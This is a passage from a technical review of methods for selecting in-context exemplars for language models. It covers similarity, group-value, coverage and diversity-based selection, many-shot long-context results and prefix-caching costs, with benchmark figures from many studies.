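EPR could use a reference response in place of the correct output, but the probability of one response is a poor measure of an exemplar's quality. If the instruction is to suggest a name for a rowing club and the reference is "The Early Oars", an exemplar might lead the model to suggest good names while making that one less likely. The highest-scoring exemplars might just be ones that share the reference's wording or layout, in which case the retriever would learn to match the style of whoever wrote the references.

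The alternative is to have the model write an answer with each candidate in the prompt and ask a judge to score it. Hua and colleagues rank exemplars this way but average the scores over many queries, which suits a fixed set. A retriever needs a score for each query-exemplar pair. Even with 10,000 training queries and 50 candidates each, that means generating and judging 500,000 answers.

The retriever would also learn the judge's biases. If the judge scores long, polite answers higher, exemplars with long, polite responses will tend to receive positive labels whatever the query. The retriever could then learn to return the same few well-styled exemplars every time, which a fixed set would do without the need to train a retriever.

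More specific judging might reduce this problem. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes methods that give the judge a list of weighted criteria written for each query. The judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the score is their total weight divided by the total of the positive weights. An answer that meets criteria worth 3 and 1 but misses one worth 2 scores 4/6, or 0.67. Developers use these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, but the same scores could label exemplars. Extra length would then raise an answer's score only if it satisfied another criterion.

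Some methods avoid the problem by using signals that don't require knowing the query's answer. One of these, TopK + ConE, did only slightly better than similarity retrieval in Hua and colleagues' test. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear how BESC, or in-context learning in general, performs on open-ended tasks such as dialogue and creative writing.

### SPICA: selecting by a group's values

*Spica* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses human ratings instead of correct answers to choose exemplars that reflect a particular group's values. The raters were 544 people in the United States from four groups, split by party (Republican or Democrat) and by whether they regularly took part in religious activities. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how appropriate different kinds of response were to prompts on difficult or controversial topics.

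SPICA combines similarity with two measures of how a group rated an exemplar. Stability is high when the group's members agree with one another. Contrast is high when each member rates some responses much better than others. If three people all give a refusal 5 and a direct answer 1, both measures are high. If all three give both responses 3, stability is high but contrast is zero, so the exemplar says little about what the group wants. The combined distance between a query $x$ and an exemplar $x'$ is

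$$\bar{d}(x, x') = w_d\, d(x, x') + w_s\, g_{\text{stability}}(x') + w_c\, g_{\text{contrast}}(x') + c$$

where $d$ is the ordinary embedding distance. Chen and colleagues fit the weights separately for each group, so that $\bar{d}$ predicts how far the group's ratings for the exemplar differ from its ratings for the query.

They tested SPICA on GPT-4o, which is post-trained, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They call both "base models", meaning only the models they started from. A further 120 people rated the final answers. On GPT-4o, similarity retrieval raised ratings from the two Democratic groups by 0.11 and 0.13 points over the model's usual answers, but lowered those from the two Republican groups by 0.07 and 0.11. SPICA raised ratings from all four groups by 0.05 to 0.10 points. On Llama, SPICA made almost no difference.

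These effects are small, and across all groups combined no method was significantly better than another. SPICA's gain over similarity was 0.16 points for each Republican group, with p-values of 0.044 and 0.051, neither of which would be significant after correcting for testing four groups. SPICA's best version also showed the model both a preferred and a disliked response, while the similarity baseline showed only the preferred one, so the prompts differed in more than which exemplars were selected.

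When Chen and colleagues pooled the four groups into one, stability and contrast added little beyond similarity. Group-based selection therefore seems useful mainly when a developer wants answers suited to a particular group. It also doesn't show how one prompt can serve several conflicting values, a problem that *PICACO* addresses.

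## Does it help to choose exemplars that differ and cover the query?

Choosing exemplars as a group helps most when the answer must combine several parts in a format the model doesn't know, such as a database query. In some tests of this kind, sets chosen to cover the query beat the exemplars most similar to it by more than 20 percentage points. On classification and school maths the gain is small, and choosing by similarity alone sometimes does better. Nobody seems to have tested choosing exemplars as a group on open-ended instructions.

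### Similarity, diversity and coverage

The five prompts nearest to Han's request for a poem about the first ten elements were a question about boiling points and four poem requests, including ones about a silly king and an angry banana. All five are similar to the query in some way, but the set has little diversity because four of them ask for much the same thing.

Coverage depends on what the query asks for, which here is a poem about elements that works as a memory aid and has one line for each element. The five prompts cover the poem and the elements, but none asks for a memory aid or for one line per item. Replacing the banana prompt with a question about mortgages would make the set more diverse without covering more of the query. Replacing it with a request for a rhyme about the order of the planets would improve both diversity and coverage.

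Coverage helps only if the model can combine what separate exemplars show. Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, tested this on several models, including the original GPT-3. The task was to join the last letters of two words, and each exemplar included a worked explanation with one step blanked out. GPT-3 scored 16.0% when the exemplars left out the individual letters and 49.5% when they left out the joining step. With a mixture of both kinds, it scored 56.5%, close to its 59.0% with complete explanations.

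### Three ways to score a set

Maximal marginal relevance comes from document search. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed it to reduce repetition among search results while keeping them relevant. Ye, Iyer and colleagues applied it to exemplars. If $q$ is the query and $T$ is the set chosen so far, the next exemplar is

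$$\arg\max_{d \notin T}\; \lambda\, S(q, d) - (1-\lambda) \max_{d' \in T} S(d, d')$$

where $S$ is a similarity score, such as the cosine similarity between embeddings, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between relevance and diversity. Suppose the banana poem is already in the prompt and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the king poem has a similarity of 0.60 to the query and 0.80 to the banana poem, it scores 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10. If the boiling-point question has similarities of 0.55 and 0.20, it scores 0.275 − 0.10 = 0.175, so the program picks it even though it is further from the query.

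Determinantal selection scores the whole set at once. The version in Ye, Wu and colleagues (2023), *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning*, is

$$\log\det(L'_S) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i \in S} r_i + \log\det(L_S)$$

where $r_i$ is the relevance of exemplar $i$ to the query and $L_S$ is the table of similarities between the exemplars in the set $S$. A smaller $\lambda$ gives more weight to relevance. For two exemplars with embeddings of length 1 and similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$. It is 0.96 when $s$ is 0.2 but only about 0.10 when $s$ is 0.95, and two identical exemplars give zero, which rules the set out.

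Neither formula checks whether the set matches every part of the query. Set coverage does this directly. Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023), in *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, define it as

$$\text{setcov}(x, Z) = \sum_{s \in S_x} \max_{z \in Z} c(s, z)$$

where $S_x$ is the set of parts of the query $x$, $Z$ is the set of exemplars, and $c(s,z)$ measures how well exemplar $z$ matches part $s$. Each part counts only its best match, so a second exemplar that matches the same part equally well adds nothing. In their main method, Set-BSR, the parts are the query's tokens. An encoder gives each token an embedding that reflects its context, and $c(s,z)$ is the token's similarity to the closest token in the exemplar.

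The program builds the set greedily, adding whichever exemplar raises the total most. When no exemplar raises it, the program starts a fresh cover and continues until the prompt has enough exemplars.

### When similarity and coverage disagree

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the difference with the request "Add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow", which the model must turn into a calendar command. The first three exemplars in the table are theirs, but the fourth and all the scores are invented.

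| Exemplar | Meeting | Jim | His manager | Tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an appointment with Jim for tomorrow | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Add a meeting with Jim tomorrow | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Schedule a meeting with Doug and his boss for next week | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Will it rain on Sunday? | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With room for two exemplars, ranking by total picks the two requests about Jim. Their combined coverage is 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.2 + 1.0 = 3.2, compared with 3.1 for the first request, the appointment, alone. Greedy coverage also starts with the appointment, but then picks the exemplar that adds the most coverage. The second Jim request would add only 0.1, while Doug's meeting would add 0.7, so greedy coverage picks Doug's meeting, for a total of 3.8. The question about rain would add nothing, although it differs most from the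 appointment.

In Gupta and colleagues' illustration, the model failed when the prompt contained the two Jim requests, because neither showed how to look up a manager. It wrote the correct command when the prompt included the example about Doug's meeting.

### Where coverage helps most

The gains are largest on compositional tests, where the query needs a combination of parts that is rare or missing in the pool. Most of these tests use semantic parsing, the task of translating a sentence into a formal command or database query. The model may never have seen the formal language, so it has to learn the language from the exemplars.

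*Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization* (Levy, Bogin and Berant, 2022) compares several ways of choosing 24 exemplars for Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on code. Cover-Utt picks exemplars to cover the words of the query. Cover-LS has a smaller model predict the answer, breaks the prediction into fragments, and looks for exemplars that contain them, starting with the largest fragments. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on GeoQuery, which contains questions about US geography, and SMCalFlow-CS, which contains requests about calendars and company staff.

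| Selection | GeoQuery, ordinary test | GeoQuery, longer answers than in the pool | SMCalFlow-CS, ordinary test | SMCalFlow-CS, 32 combined examples in the pool | SMCalFlow-CS, no combined examples in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.7 | 30.7 | 43.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Similarity (BM25) | 86.3 | 64.3 | 81.7 | 50.3 | 17.0 |
| Determinantal | 87.0 | 74.3 | 79.3 | 59.7 | 34.7 |
| Cover-Utt | 89.0 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 69.7 | 35.3 |
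| Cover-LS | 88.7 | 72.7 | 86.0 | 73.5 | 0.3 |

On ordinary tests, the best coverage method beat similarity-based selection by 3 to 4 points. The gap grew to 23 points when queries combined calendar and staff requests and the pool held only 32 such combinations. Determinantal selection also beat similarity-based selection there, but covering the query did better. Across all ten tests, the two coverage methods beat determinantal selection on seven.

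Cover-LS failed completely when the pool had no combined examples, because the smaller model's guesses were all wrong. Choosing exemplars that cover the words of the query requires no guesses, and it still scored twice as high as choosing them by similarity. Four exemplars from Cover-LS also did about as well as 24 chosen by similarity.

Gupta and colleagues tested prompts with eight exemplars on six semantic parsing datasets. The table shows average accuracy for three of their seven models. EPR, the retriever described earlier, and CEIL, the determinantal method from Ye, Wu and colleagues, were both trained on signals from GPT-Neo.

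| Selection | GPT-Neo 2.7B | LLaMA 13B | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.5 | 9.8 | 20.7 |
| Cosine similarity | 28.8 | 38.7 | 53.4 |
| BM25 | 31.2 | 42.8 | 60.9 |
| EPR | 38.3 | 48.1 | 58.5 |
| CEIL | 38.1 | 49.9 | 64.0 |
| Token matching, exemplars ranked separately | 34.1 | 46.5 | 61.2 |
| Token matching, Set-BSR | 35.8 | 51.4 | 70.3 |

The last two rows use the same token scores, so the difference between them is the fairest measure of set selection. It is 1.7 points on GPT-Neo, 4.9 on LLaMA and 9.1 on Codex, so stronger models seem better at combining exemplars. Set-BSR needs no training, yet it beat both trained retrievers on the two larger models. On the SMCalFlow-CS test with 32 combined examples, Codex scored 11.9% with cosine similarity, 31.5% with separate token matching and 61.2% with Set-BSR.

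CEIL's results give reason not to credit diversity for every gain. Ye, Wu and colleagues trained CEIL by sampling 50 sets of 16 exemplars for each training query and scoring each set by the probability GPT-Neo assigned to the correct answer. Over 12 datasets, CEIL averaged 56.8%, against 53.4% for EPR and 45.7% for selection by similarity with an untrained encoder. But determinantal selection with the same untrained encoder scored 45.4%, no better than similarity.

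Even with CEIL's trained encoder, the determinantal step, which chooses exemplars as a diverse set, added little. It scored 60.73% on the full SMCalFlow dataset, against 59.95% for taking the nearest exemplars. Training on whole sets had already improved the encoder enough for a simple ranking to do nearly as well as diverse selection.

### Where it adds little

Gupta and colleagues also ran Set-BSR on tasks where the pool already contains examples much like the query. They used Codex for GSM8K (school maths) and DROP (reading and arithmetic), and GPT-Neo for the other three tasks.

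| Selection | GSM8K | DROP | MNLI | PAWS | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.6 | 62.7 | 41.9 | 48.0 | 86.9 |
| Cosine similarity | 64.0 | 65.4 | 44.0 | 52.5 | 81.9 |
| Token matching, ranked separately | 68.1 | 68.1 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 90.9 |
| Token matching, Set-BSR | 67.4 | 66.4 | 78.6 | 74.9 | 61.5 |

Set selection helped only on MNLI, and it did badly on SST-2, where the model judges whether film reviews are positive. A short review has few parts, so once the first exemplar has matched most of them, the greedy method adds others to cover whatever small part remains. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this can mean choosing exemplars that are individually less relevant. The large gain from token matching on MNLI may not generalize either, since their encoder had already been fine-tuned on MNLI.

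Maximal marginal relevance gives smaller but steadier gains. Ye, Iyer and colleagues used it to choose eight exemplars for a later version of Codex, and accuracy rose from 66.7% to 68.2% on GSM8K, from 75.9% to 78.1% on commonsense questions, and from 75.6% to 77.8% on a task like MNLI. The method did best when $\lambda$ was 0.5 or 0.6. Setting $\lambda$ to zero, which ignores relevance to the query after the first choice, lowered GSM8K accuracy to 63.5%.

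Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, argue that harder tasks benefit more from diversity. In their tests of Llama 3.1 8B with four exemplars, the clearest support comes from GeoQuery, where a method that balances similarity and diversity scored 71.1%, against 62.8% for similarity alone and 12.5% for random exemplars. Another method, which narrows the pool to 100 varied exemplars and then retrieves the nearest of those, beat similarity alone by 75.7% to 73.5% on SQuAD and 74.5% to 72.7% on SciQ, both reading tests, and by 66.9% to 65.3% on GSM-Plus-Mini, a maths test. Random exemplars did about as well as this method on all three, so the gain may come from avoiding near neighbours rather than from deliberate variety. On GSM8K, all the methods scored within half a point of one another. Both maths results come from the instruction-tuned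 version of the model.

In a further test, the base model scored less than 8 points lower on SQuAD with one exemplar than with four, but more than 20 points lower on GeoQuery. This suggests that GeoQuery is different because the model had to learn the query language from the prompt, while on SQuAD it mostly needed to see the answer format.

In the most recent comparison, *Revisiting What Makes a Good Context Subset*, Li, Chaudhary and Bhaskara (2026) found that no selector was best everywhere. They tested eight small open models, some base and some instruction-tuned, on seven datasets with five exemplars. Their own method, RES, is a form of coverage. It picks the exemplar closest to the query's embedding, subtracts the part of the query's embedding that the exemplar accounts for, and then picks the exemplar closest to what remains.

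RES beat maximal marginal relevance in 34 of 56 pairings of model and dataset but beat plain similarity in only 16. On MathQA, a set of maths problems, similarity raised accuracy by 11.2 points over using no exemplars, while RES raised it by 4.8 and maximal marginal relevance by 4.6. Li, Chaudhary and Bhaskara suggest that many of these problems follow reusable templates, so the nearest exemplar shows the right procedure. On StrategyQA, whose questions depend on outside facts that the wording doesn't reveal, every method did worse on average than using no exemplars.

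### Covering topics the model knows poorly

Matching words or embeddings can miss what a question is really about. TopicK, the method in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, works with topics instead. A small neural network estimates how strongly each topic $t$ figures in the query ($\hat{t}_{x,t}$) and in each exemplar ($\hat{t}_{d,t}$). The method also estimates the model's knowledge of the topic ($\hat{t}_{\text{LM},t}$) from how often it answers pool questions on that topic correctly without exemplars. An exemplar's score is

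$$r(x, d) = \sum_t \frac{\hat{t}_{x,t}\,\hat{t}_{d,t}}{\hat{t}_{\text{LM},t}}$$

plus a weighted term for ordinary cosine similarity. After the first pick, $\hat{t}_{d,t}$ counts only what the exemplar would add to the topics already covered.

In one example, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model is asked to name organisms that mainly eat plants. The network gives the topic "omnivore" a weight of 0.90 and "herbivore" 0.87. The model's knowledge score is 0.85 for omnivores and 0.75 for herbivores. Dividing weight by knowledge gives herbivores the higher priority, 1.16 against 1.06. TopicK picks a question about carnivores first, then herbivores, then omnivores.

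The evaluation used six datasets of multiple-choice and sentence-comparison questions. On medical exam questions, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 39.8% with exemplars chosen by similarity, 40.3% with Set-BSR and 41.8% with TopicK. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored 74.3% with similarity and 78.6% with TopicK. Dropping the rule against repeating topics lowered the small Llama model's scores by 1.0 to 1.8 points on three datasets, so avoiding redundancy accounts for some of the gain. All of the open models in this study were instruction-tuned, which makes it weaker evidence about base models.

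### Fixed sets that cover the expected queries

A developer can also choose a fixed set that covers the range of queries the model is likely to receive. Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022) did this in *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* because writing correct answers for a large pool of examples is expensive. They looked for the few unanswered examples that would be most worth answering.

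Their method, vote-k, has each unlabelled example vote for its 150 nearest neighbours. The score of candidate $u$ is

$$\text{score}(u) = \sum_{v} \rho^{-n(v)}$$

where the sum runs over the unchosen examples $v$ that vote for $u$, $n(v)$ is the number of $v$'s neighbours already chosen, and $\rho$ is 10. An example's vote therefore falls to a tenth each time the method picks one of its neighbours. Suppose one candidate has 100 voters, and 60 of them already have one chosen neighbour. Its score is 40 + 60 × 0.1 = 46, so it loses to a candidate with 50 voters in an untouched region.

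The method chooses the first tenth of its examples by voting. It then uses them as exemplars, measures how confident the language model is on each unchosen example, and picks the other nine tenths from across the range of confidence, leaving out the examples on which the model is most confident.

With a budget of 18 examples, all of them fit in the prompt, so every query got the same set. Over ten datasets, the vote-k set beat 18 random examples by 5.8 points on average. The score rose from 39.8% to 47.6% on five-way sentiment classification and from 33.6% to 42.8% on tracking what a customer wants in a dialogue. On six of the ten tasks, the 18 fixed exemplars also beat retrieval from a pool of 100 random ones. A small fixed set that represents the expected queries well can thus do better than retrieval from a larger, less carefully chosen pool.

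On the sentiment task, choosing examples that were both diverse and typical worked better than using either criterion alone. With a budget of 100 examples and similarity retrieval, vote-k, which uses both criteria, scored 53.0%, compared with 48.5% for a method that only spread its choices apart, 45.6% for one that only looked for typical examples, and 44.2% for random choice. A pool chosen by vote-k still needs a good retriever. When Su and colleagues drew exemplars at random from the 100, the vote-k pool scored 35.6% on the dialogue task and a random pool scored 43.8%.

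*Verb-ICL* (2026) applies Gupta and colleagues' formula to the same problem. It treats the unlabelled pool as one long query and greedily picks the examples that cover the most tokens in it. *UCS* (2026) instead adds a coverage term to the score of an existing selector, such as vote-k or a determinantal method.

### Open-ended instructions

None of these studies tested open-ended instructions with a judge. Han compared similarity retrieval with random exemplars and with no exemplars, but not with a diverse or covering set, so it is unknown whether replacing three of the poems would have produced better verses about the elements.

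The nearest evidence comes from fixed sets. Hua and colleagues' fixed set without a refusal did far worse on safety than their set with one, so covering harmful requests clearly matters. Covering more kinds of ordinary request seems to matter much less, since expanding URIAL from three exemplars to eight barely changed its average score. Random exemplars from SkillMix, in which each exchange combines two skills, did well in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but that could be due to the quality of the responses as easily as the range of skills.

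Most requests to an assistant are probably more like SQuAD than GeoQuery, because a base model can already write a poem or a list and the exemplars mainly have to show that it should. Coverage may still help with requests that combine unusual requirements, such as Han's poem, or that ask for a format that was rare in the training data.

Token coverage can only match what the query's words express. Someone asking how to get into a neighbour's email account doesn't mention refusal, so the formula doesn't favour exemplars that demonstrate one. Selecting for diversity could also cause problems in a pool written by many people, because methods that compare only the instructions would ignore differences in the responses' tone and length, and a base model imitates both.

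## Does selection still matter when hundreds of exemplars fit?

On classification tasks, choosing exemplars for each query matters less as the prompt gets longer, because a big enough random set already contains exemplars similar to most queries. The advantage usually shrinks to a few points, and on some reasoning tasks the exemplars nearest the query do worse than an unselected set. On open-ended instructions, base models stop improving after about 10 to 30 exemplars.

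### How much of a pool fits in a prompt

A model's context window is the most text it can process at once. Llama 2's window was about 4,000 tokens, while Llama 3.1's is 128,000 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's is 2 million.

Classification exemplars are short, so a long window can hold most of a pool. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) uses the TREC question-sorting dataset, whose 5,452 exemplars average 23 tokens each and would take about 124,000 tokens in total. A fixed set could include them all, leaving a retriever nothing to choose.

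Instruction pools are much larger. The random exemplars in Han's prompts averaged about 280 tokens, so all 9,716 pairs in that pool would need roughly 2.7 million tokens. Zhao and colleagues could fit about 50 SkillMix exemplars into Mistral 7B's window and up to 250, about 6% of the dataset, into Llama 3.1 8B's.

### Random sets catch up on classification

Bertsch and colleagues compared BM25 retrieval with random sets on five classification datasets, using models of about 7 billion parameters. These included versions of Llama 2 that other developers had adapted to longer windows. The table shows BM25's lead in percentage points, calculated from the published scores, when the prompt was as full as the model allowed. The number of exemplars is in brackets.

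| Dataset (labels) | Llama 2 7B, 4,000-token window | 32,000-token version | 80,000-token version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (6) | 5.1 (140) | 1.5 (1,129) | 2.6 (2,000) |
| TREC-fine (50) | 17.4 (131) | 6.0 (1,056) | 4.2 (2,000) |
| NLU (68) | 11.5 (162) | 4.8 (1,309) | 2.6 (2,000) |
| Banking-77 (77) | 36.0 (100) | 11.9 (838) | 5.0 (1,750) |
| Clinic-150 (151) | 26.7 (145) | 5.4 (1,169) | 4.4 (2,000) |

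The largest change is on Banking-77, a set of customer questions to a bank, where BM25's lead fell from 51.5 points with one exemplar to 4.9 with 1,500. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that using one random set lowers scores by at most five points at the longest contexts. That holds for the 80,000-token model, but with the 32,000-token version, 838 random exemplars still scored 12 points below BM25 on Banking-77. When a task has dozens of labels, a few hundred random exemplars aren't enough to replace a retriever.

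Retrieval also needs far fewer exemplars. On Banking-77, the original Llama 2 scored 92.4% with 100 retrieved exemplars, while the 80,000-token version scored 88.0% with 1,750 random ones.

The pattern differed for summarising chat conversations, the one generation task in the study. Scores rose until the prompt held at least 250 exemplars, but retrieval made almost no difference. At the largest sizes, random exemplars beat BM25 on three of the five models, and the two methods differed by less than half a point on every model, on a 100-point measure of similarity to a reference summary.

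### Finding relevant exemplars inside the prompt

Bertsch and colleagues suggest that a long random set works because the model's attention picks out the exemplars most relevant to the query, the same job a retriever does before the prompt reaches the model. To test this, they divided 500 Banking-77 exemplars into blocks of 50. Each exemplar could attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt, while the query could still attend to everything. Accuracy fell only from 80.0% to 77.5%. The model therefore gains little from comparing distant exemplars with one another, and a long prompt helps mainly because it contains more candidates.

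Some models are better than others at using a relevant exemplar among many unrelated ones. *Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) hid an exact copy of the query, with its correct label, among up to 127 unrelated exemplars. Mistral, Llama and the small Phi-3 model stayed almost perfectly accurate, but Qwen 2.5 7B got worse as the number of unrelated exemplars grew.

Retrieved sets also gain less from extra length because the best matches go in first. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two Gemini models on TREC with 50 labels. Accuracy barely changed beyond 50 similar exemplars. With random exemplars, accuracy was still rising at 200 but remained lower than with similar ones.

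### Elaborate selection on 18 datasets

Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* that selection barely matters. They ran Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets covering translation, summarisation, reasoning and classification, with 64 exemplars in the main comparison. They tested four selection methods and counted how often each did significantly better than random choice across the 54 model-dataset pairs.

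| Selection | Significantly better than random (of 54) |
|---|---|
| Nearest to the query | 5 |
| Diverse, one from each cluster | 7 |
| Ordered from easiest to hardest | 3 |
| Hardest only | 3 |

Thirteen of these 18 successes were in classification and none were in summarisation. Three more recent selection methods did no better overall. Adding exemplars helped more than selecting them. On the 15 datasets that left most of Gemini 1.5 Pro's context window empty, the model averaged 0.574 with random exemplars and 0.586 with the best selector for each dataset. When Baek and colleagues added about 1,500 exemplars that Gemini had written and filtered, the average rose to 0.601.

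The lack of significant gains doesn't prove that the methods are equal. Baek and colleagues ran each translation and summarisation test only three times, so they could easily have missed a small improvement.

Prompt length can't fully explain the result either, because 64 exemplars is not many, and Llama 2 7B still did far better with retrieval than without it when given about 100. The difference between the models is a more likely explanation. Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 70B are newer and much larger than Llama 2 7B, and may need less help to recognise a task. Baek and colleagues point instead to coverage, because the embeddings of 64 exemplars already spanned over 80% of the region spanned by the full dataset on almost every task.

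Filling the window can also hurt performance, which in the same study generally began to fall once exemplars took up more than a quarter of it. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), which covers languages with little training data, gains levelled off at between 16,000 and 65,000 tokens of exemplars, although the models could accept a million tokens.

### Cases where selection still matters

Wu and colleagues used Mistral 7B Instruct to sort online posts and search results by whether they promoted something illegal. With only two labels, the performance gap between similar and random exemplars narrowed from about 32 exemplars onwards. With 13 labels, similar exemplars performed much better than random ones at every size tested. But the comparison ended at 64 exemplars, only about five per label when chosen at random, because 128 didn't fit in Mistral's context window. The result is therefore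 consistent with what Bertsch and colleagues found, and doesn't show that selection still matters with hundreds of exemplars.

*Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) tested Qwen 2.5 72B with 128 and 1,024 exemplars. Selected exemplars beat random ones on all four datasets at both sizes, though the gains were generally smaller at 1,024. The largest gain was on MNLI with 128 exemplars, where selection raised accuracy from 61.6% to 77.3%. Increasing the random set from 128 to 1,024 exemplars lowered MNLI accuracy to 55.1%, so a larger random set can't always replace a selected one.

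On reasoning tasks, choosing exemplars by similarity can hurt performance at any prompt length. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* gave five models up to 128 exemplars with worked solutions, comparing the exemplars most similar to the query, the least similar, and an unselected set. The most similar exemplars worked best on Banking-77, but they consistently did worse than either alternative on geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories. The geometry problem described earlier is one such case.

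On these reasoning tasks, adding exemplars mainly helped models that write out their reasoning before answering. Qwen3 14B, one such model, rose from 66.2% to 73.1% on geometry when the prompt grew from 16 to 128 exemplars. Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, sometimes got worse with more exemplars.

The researchers also replaced every worked solution with the first exemplar's, keeping each question and final answer. This made no clear difference with 16 exemplars, but with 128 it lowered Qwen3 14B's score by 2.5 points. The model apparently learned from the methods in the solutions, which a retriever that compares only questions can't take into account.

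### Task type, labels and model

Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, measured how much a task depends on similar exemplars. They removed the 10% of exemplars least similar to the query and recorded the model's score, then did the same with the most similar 10%. The sample learning ratio averages the result over seven prompt lengths $l$, from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens:

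$$\text{SLR} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{l} \frac{\text{Perf}_{\text{least}}^{(l)}}{\text{Perf}_{\text{most}}^{(l)}}$$

If a model scores 0.80 without the least similar exemplars and 0.64 without the most similar ones, the ratio at that length is 1.25. A ratio near 1 means removing the most similar exemplars hurts performance about as much as removing the least similar ones.

Classification tasks had high ratios, while maths and summarisation were close to 1. One reasoning task also had a high ratio, but it involves naming a shape from the commands that draw it, which is much like classification. The pattern held when Zou and colleagues replaced the similar exemplars with dissimilar ones that had the same labels, so the loss didn't come only from missing labels. Their models were all instruction-tuned, and base models may behave differently.

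The number of labels affects how large a random set must be to catch up. Bertsch and colleagues found that, to reach 95% of its best accuracy, the 80,000-token Llama 2 needed 75 random exemplars on TREC (6 labels), 500 on TREC-fine (50 labels) and 1,000 on Clinic-150 (151 labels). When they removed half the labels from each dataset, the number of exemplars needed fell by more than half for Clinic-150 but rose slightly for NLU. How hard the labels are to tell apart may also matter.

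### Instruction following levels off early

Zhao and colleagues tested longer prompts on open-ended instructions with two base models, using random SkillMix exemplars and averaging over five draws. On MT-Bench, first-turn scores rose with 3, 10 and 20 exemplars, then stayed flat beyond 30, though on Llama 3.1 8B they fell slightly beyond 100. Starting with URIAL's three exemplars did not significantly change the curve.

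The same thing happened on AlpacaEval. The table shows the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4-Turbo.

| Random SkillMix exemplars | Mistral 7B v0.2 (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| 20 | 13.2 | 15.2 |
| 30 | 12.5 | 13.9 |
| 50 | 13.8 | 15.5 |

One exemplar gave Mistral more than three-quarters of its total gain, and both models were at or near their best with ten.

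Second-turn scores on MT-Bench kept falling as more single-turn exemplars were added to the prompt, and ended below those of the base model with no exemplars. Two-turn exemplars reduce this problem, but Zhao and colleagues tried at most six of them.

The best number of exemplars also depends on the model. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* extended URIAL's three exemplars to 6, 12 and 24, in several languages and with small models. In French, six worked best, and the gap between the base model and its instruction-tuned version shrank from 0.32 to 0.06 for EuroLLM, but only from 0.70 to 0.65 for a Llama model. The best number differed for other languages and model sizes.

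### Why style takes fewer exemplars than labels

Labels in a classification task are partly arbitrary. A model can't predict that a bank files one complaint under "top up failed" and a similar one under another heading until its prompt includes examples of both. Each added exemplar may cover a label or borderline case that the others missed. A retriever selects the relevant cases directly, while a random set will include them if it is long enough.

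Instruction exemplars mostly demonstrate the same style, which is to answer the request fully and in a certain tone. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that a base model can infer this style from its prompt, but that the signal is too weak for it to benefit from many exemplars. On 25 SkillMix responses, they also found that adding URIAL to Mistral's prompt substantially changed its next-token predictions only for the first few tokens, while fine-tuning on just three exemplars changed them throughout.

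Repetition explains only part of this. Fine-tuning on SkillMix kept improving scores well past this point, so the dataset contained more than the models learned from the prompt. Models that handle long contexts better might learn more of it, and the newest model tested was Llama 3.1.

Zhao and colleagues drew these exemplars at random, so their curves don't show whether 30 retrieved exemplars would beat 30 random ones. The summarisation results suggest that any gain would be small for ordinary requests. Unusual formats may again be an exception, because even 250 random exemplars may not include anything like them.

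## What does retrieval cost, and can the cost be reduced?

Under most late-2026 pricing, processing a 3,000-token retrieved set costs at least 15 times as much per query as processing URIAL's 1,011-token fixed prompt. This is because the fixed prompt is shorter and the server can process it once and reuse the result, which it usually can't do with exemplars that change for every query. Researchers have found several ways to make retrieval cheaper, but have tested only one on open-ended instructions.

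### Why a fixed set can be reused

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. In an operation called attention, the layer compares each token with the keys of earlier tokens and combines their values, giving more weight to closer matches.

A token can attend to the tokens before it but not to those after it. The keys and values for the first 1,000 tokens of a prompt are therefore the same whatever comes next. Prefix caching makes use of this:

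1. The server processes a prompt and stores the keys and values for its opening part, the prefix.
2. When another prompt arrives, the server checks whether it starts with exactly the same tokens.
3. If it does, the server loads the stored keys and values and starts computing at the first token that differs.

With a fixed set, only the query's tokens are new, but a retrieved set makes the prompt differ from the stored one early on. Suppose one query retrieves an exemplar about a carpet stain followed by one about a wool coat, and the next query retrieves the same two in the opposite order. Above the first layer, the stored vectors for the coat exemplar include information from the carpet exemplar before it. The server can't reuse them in a prompt that starts with the coat exemplar, so it has to compute both exemplars again.

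Commercial services work this way too. According to Anthropic, the prefix must match exactly, the service recomputes everything after any change in it, and segments are not cached separately.

### The cost of one query

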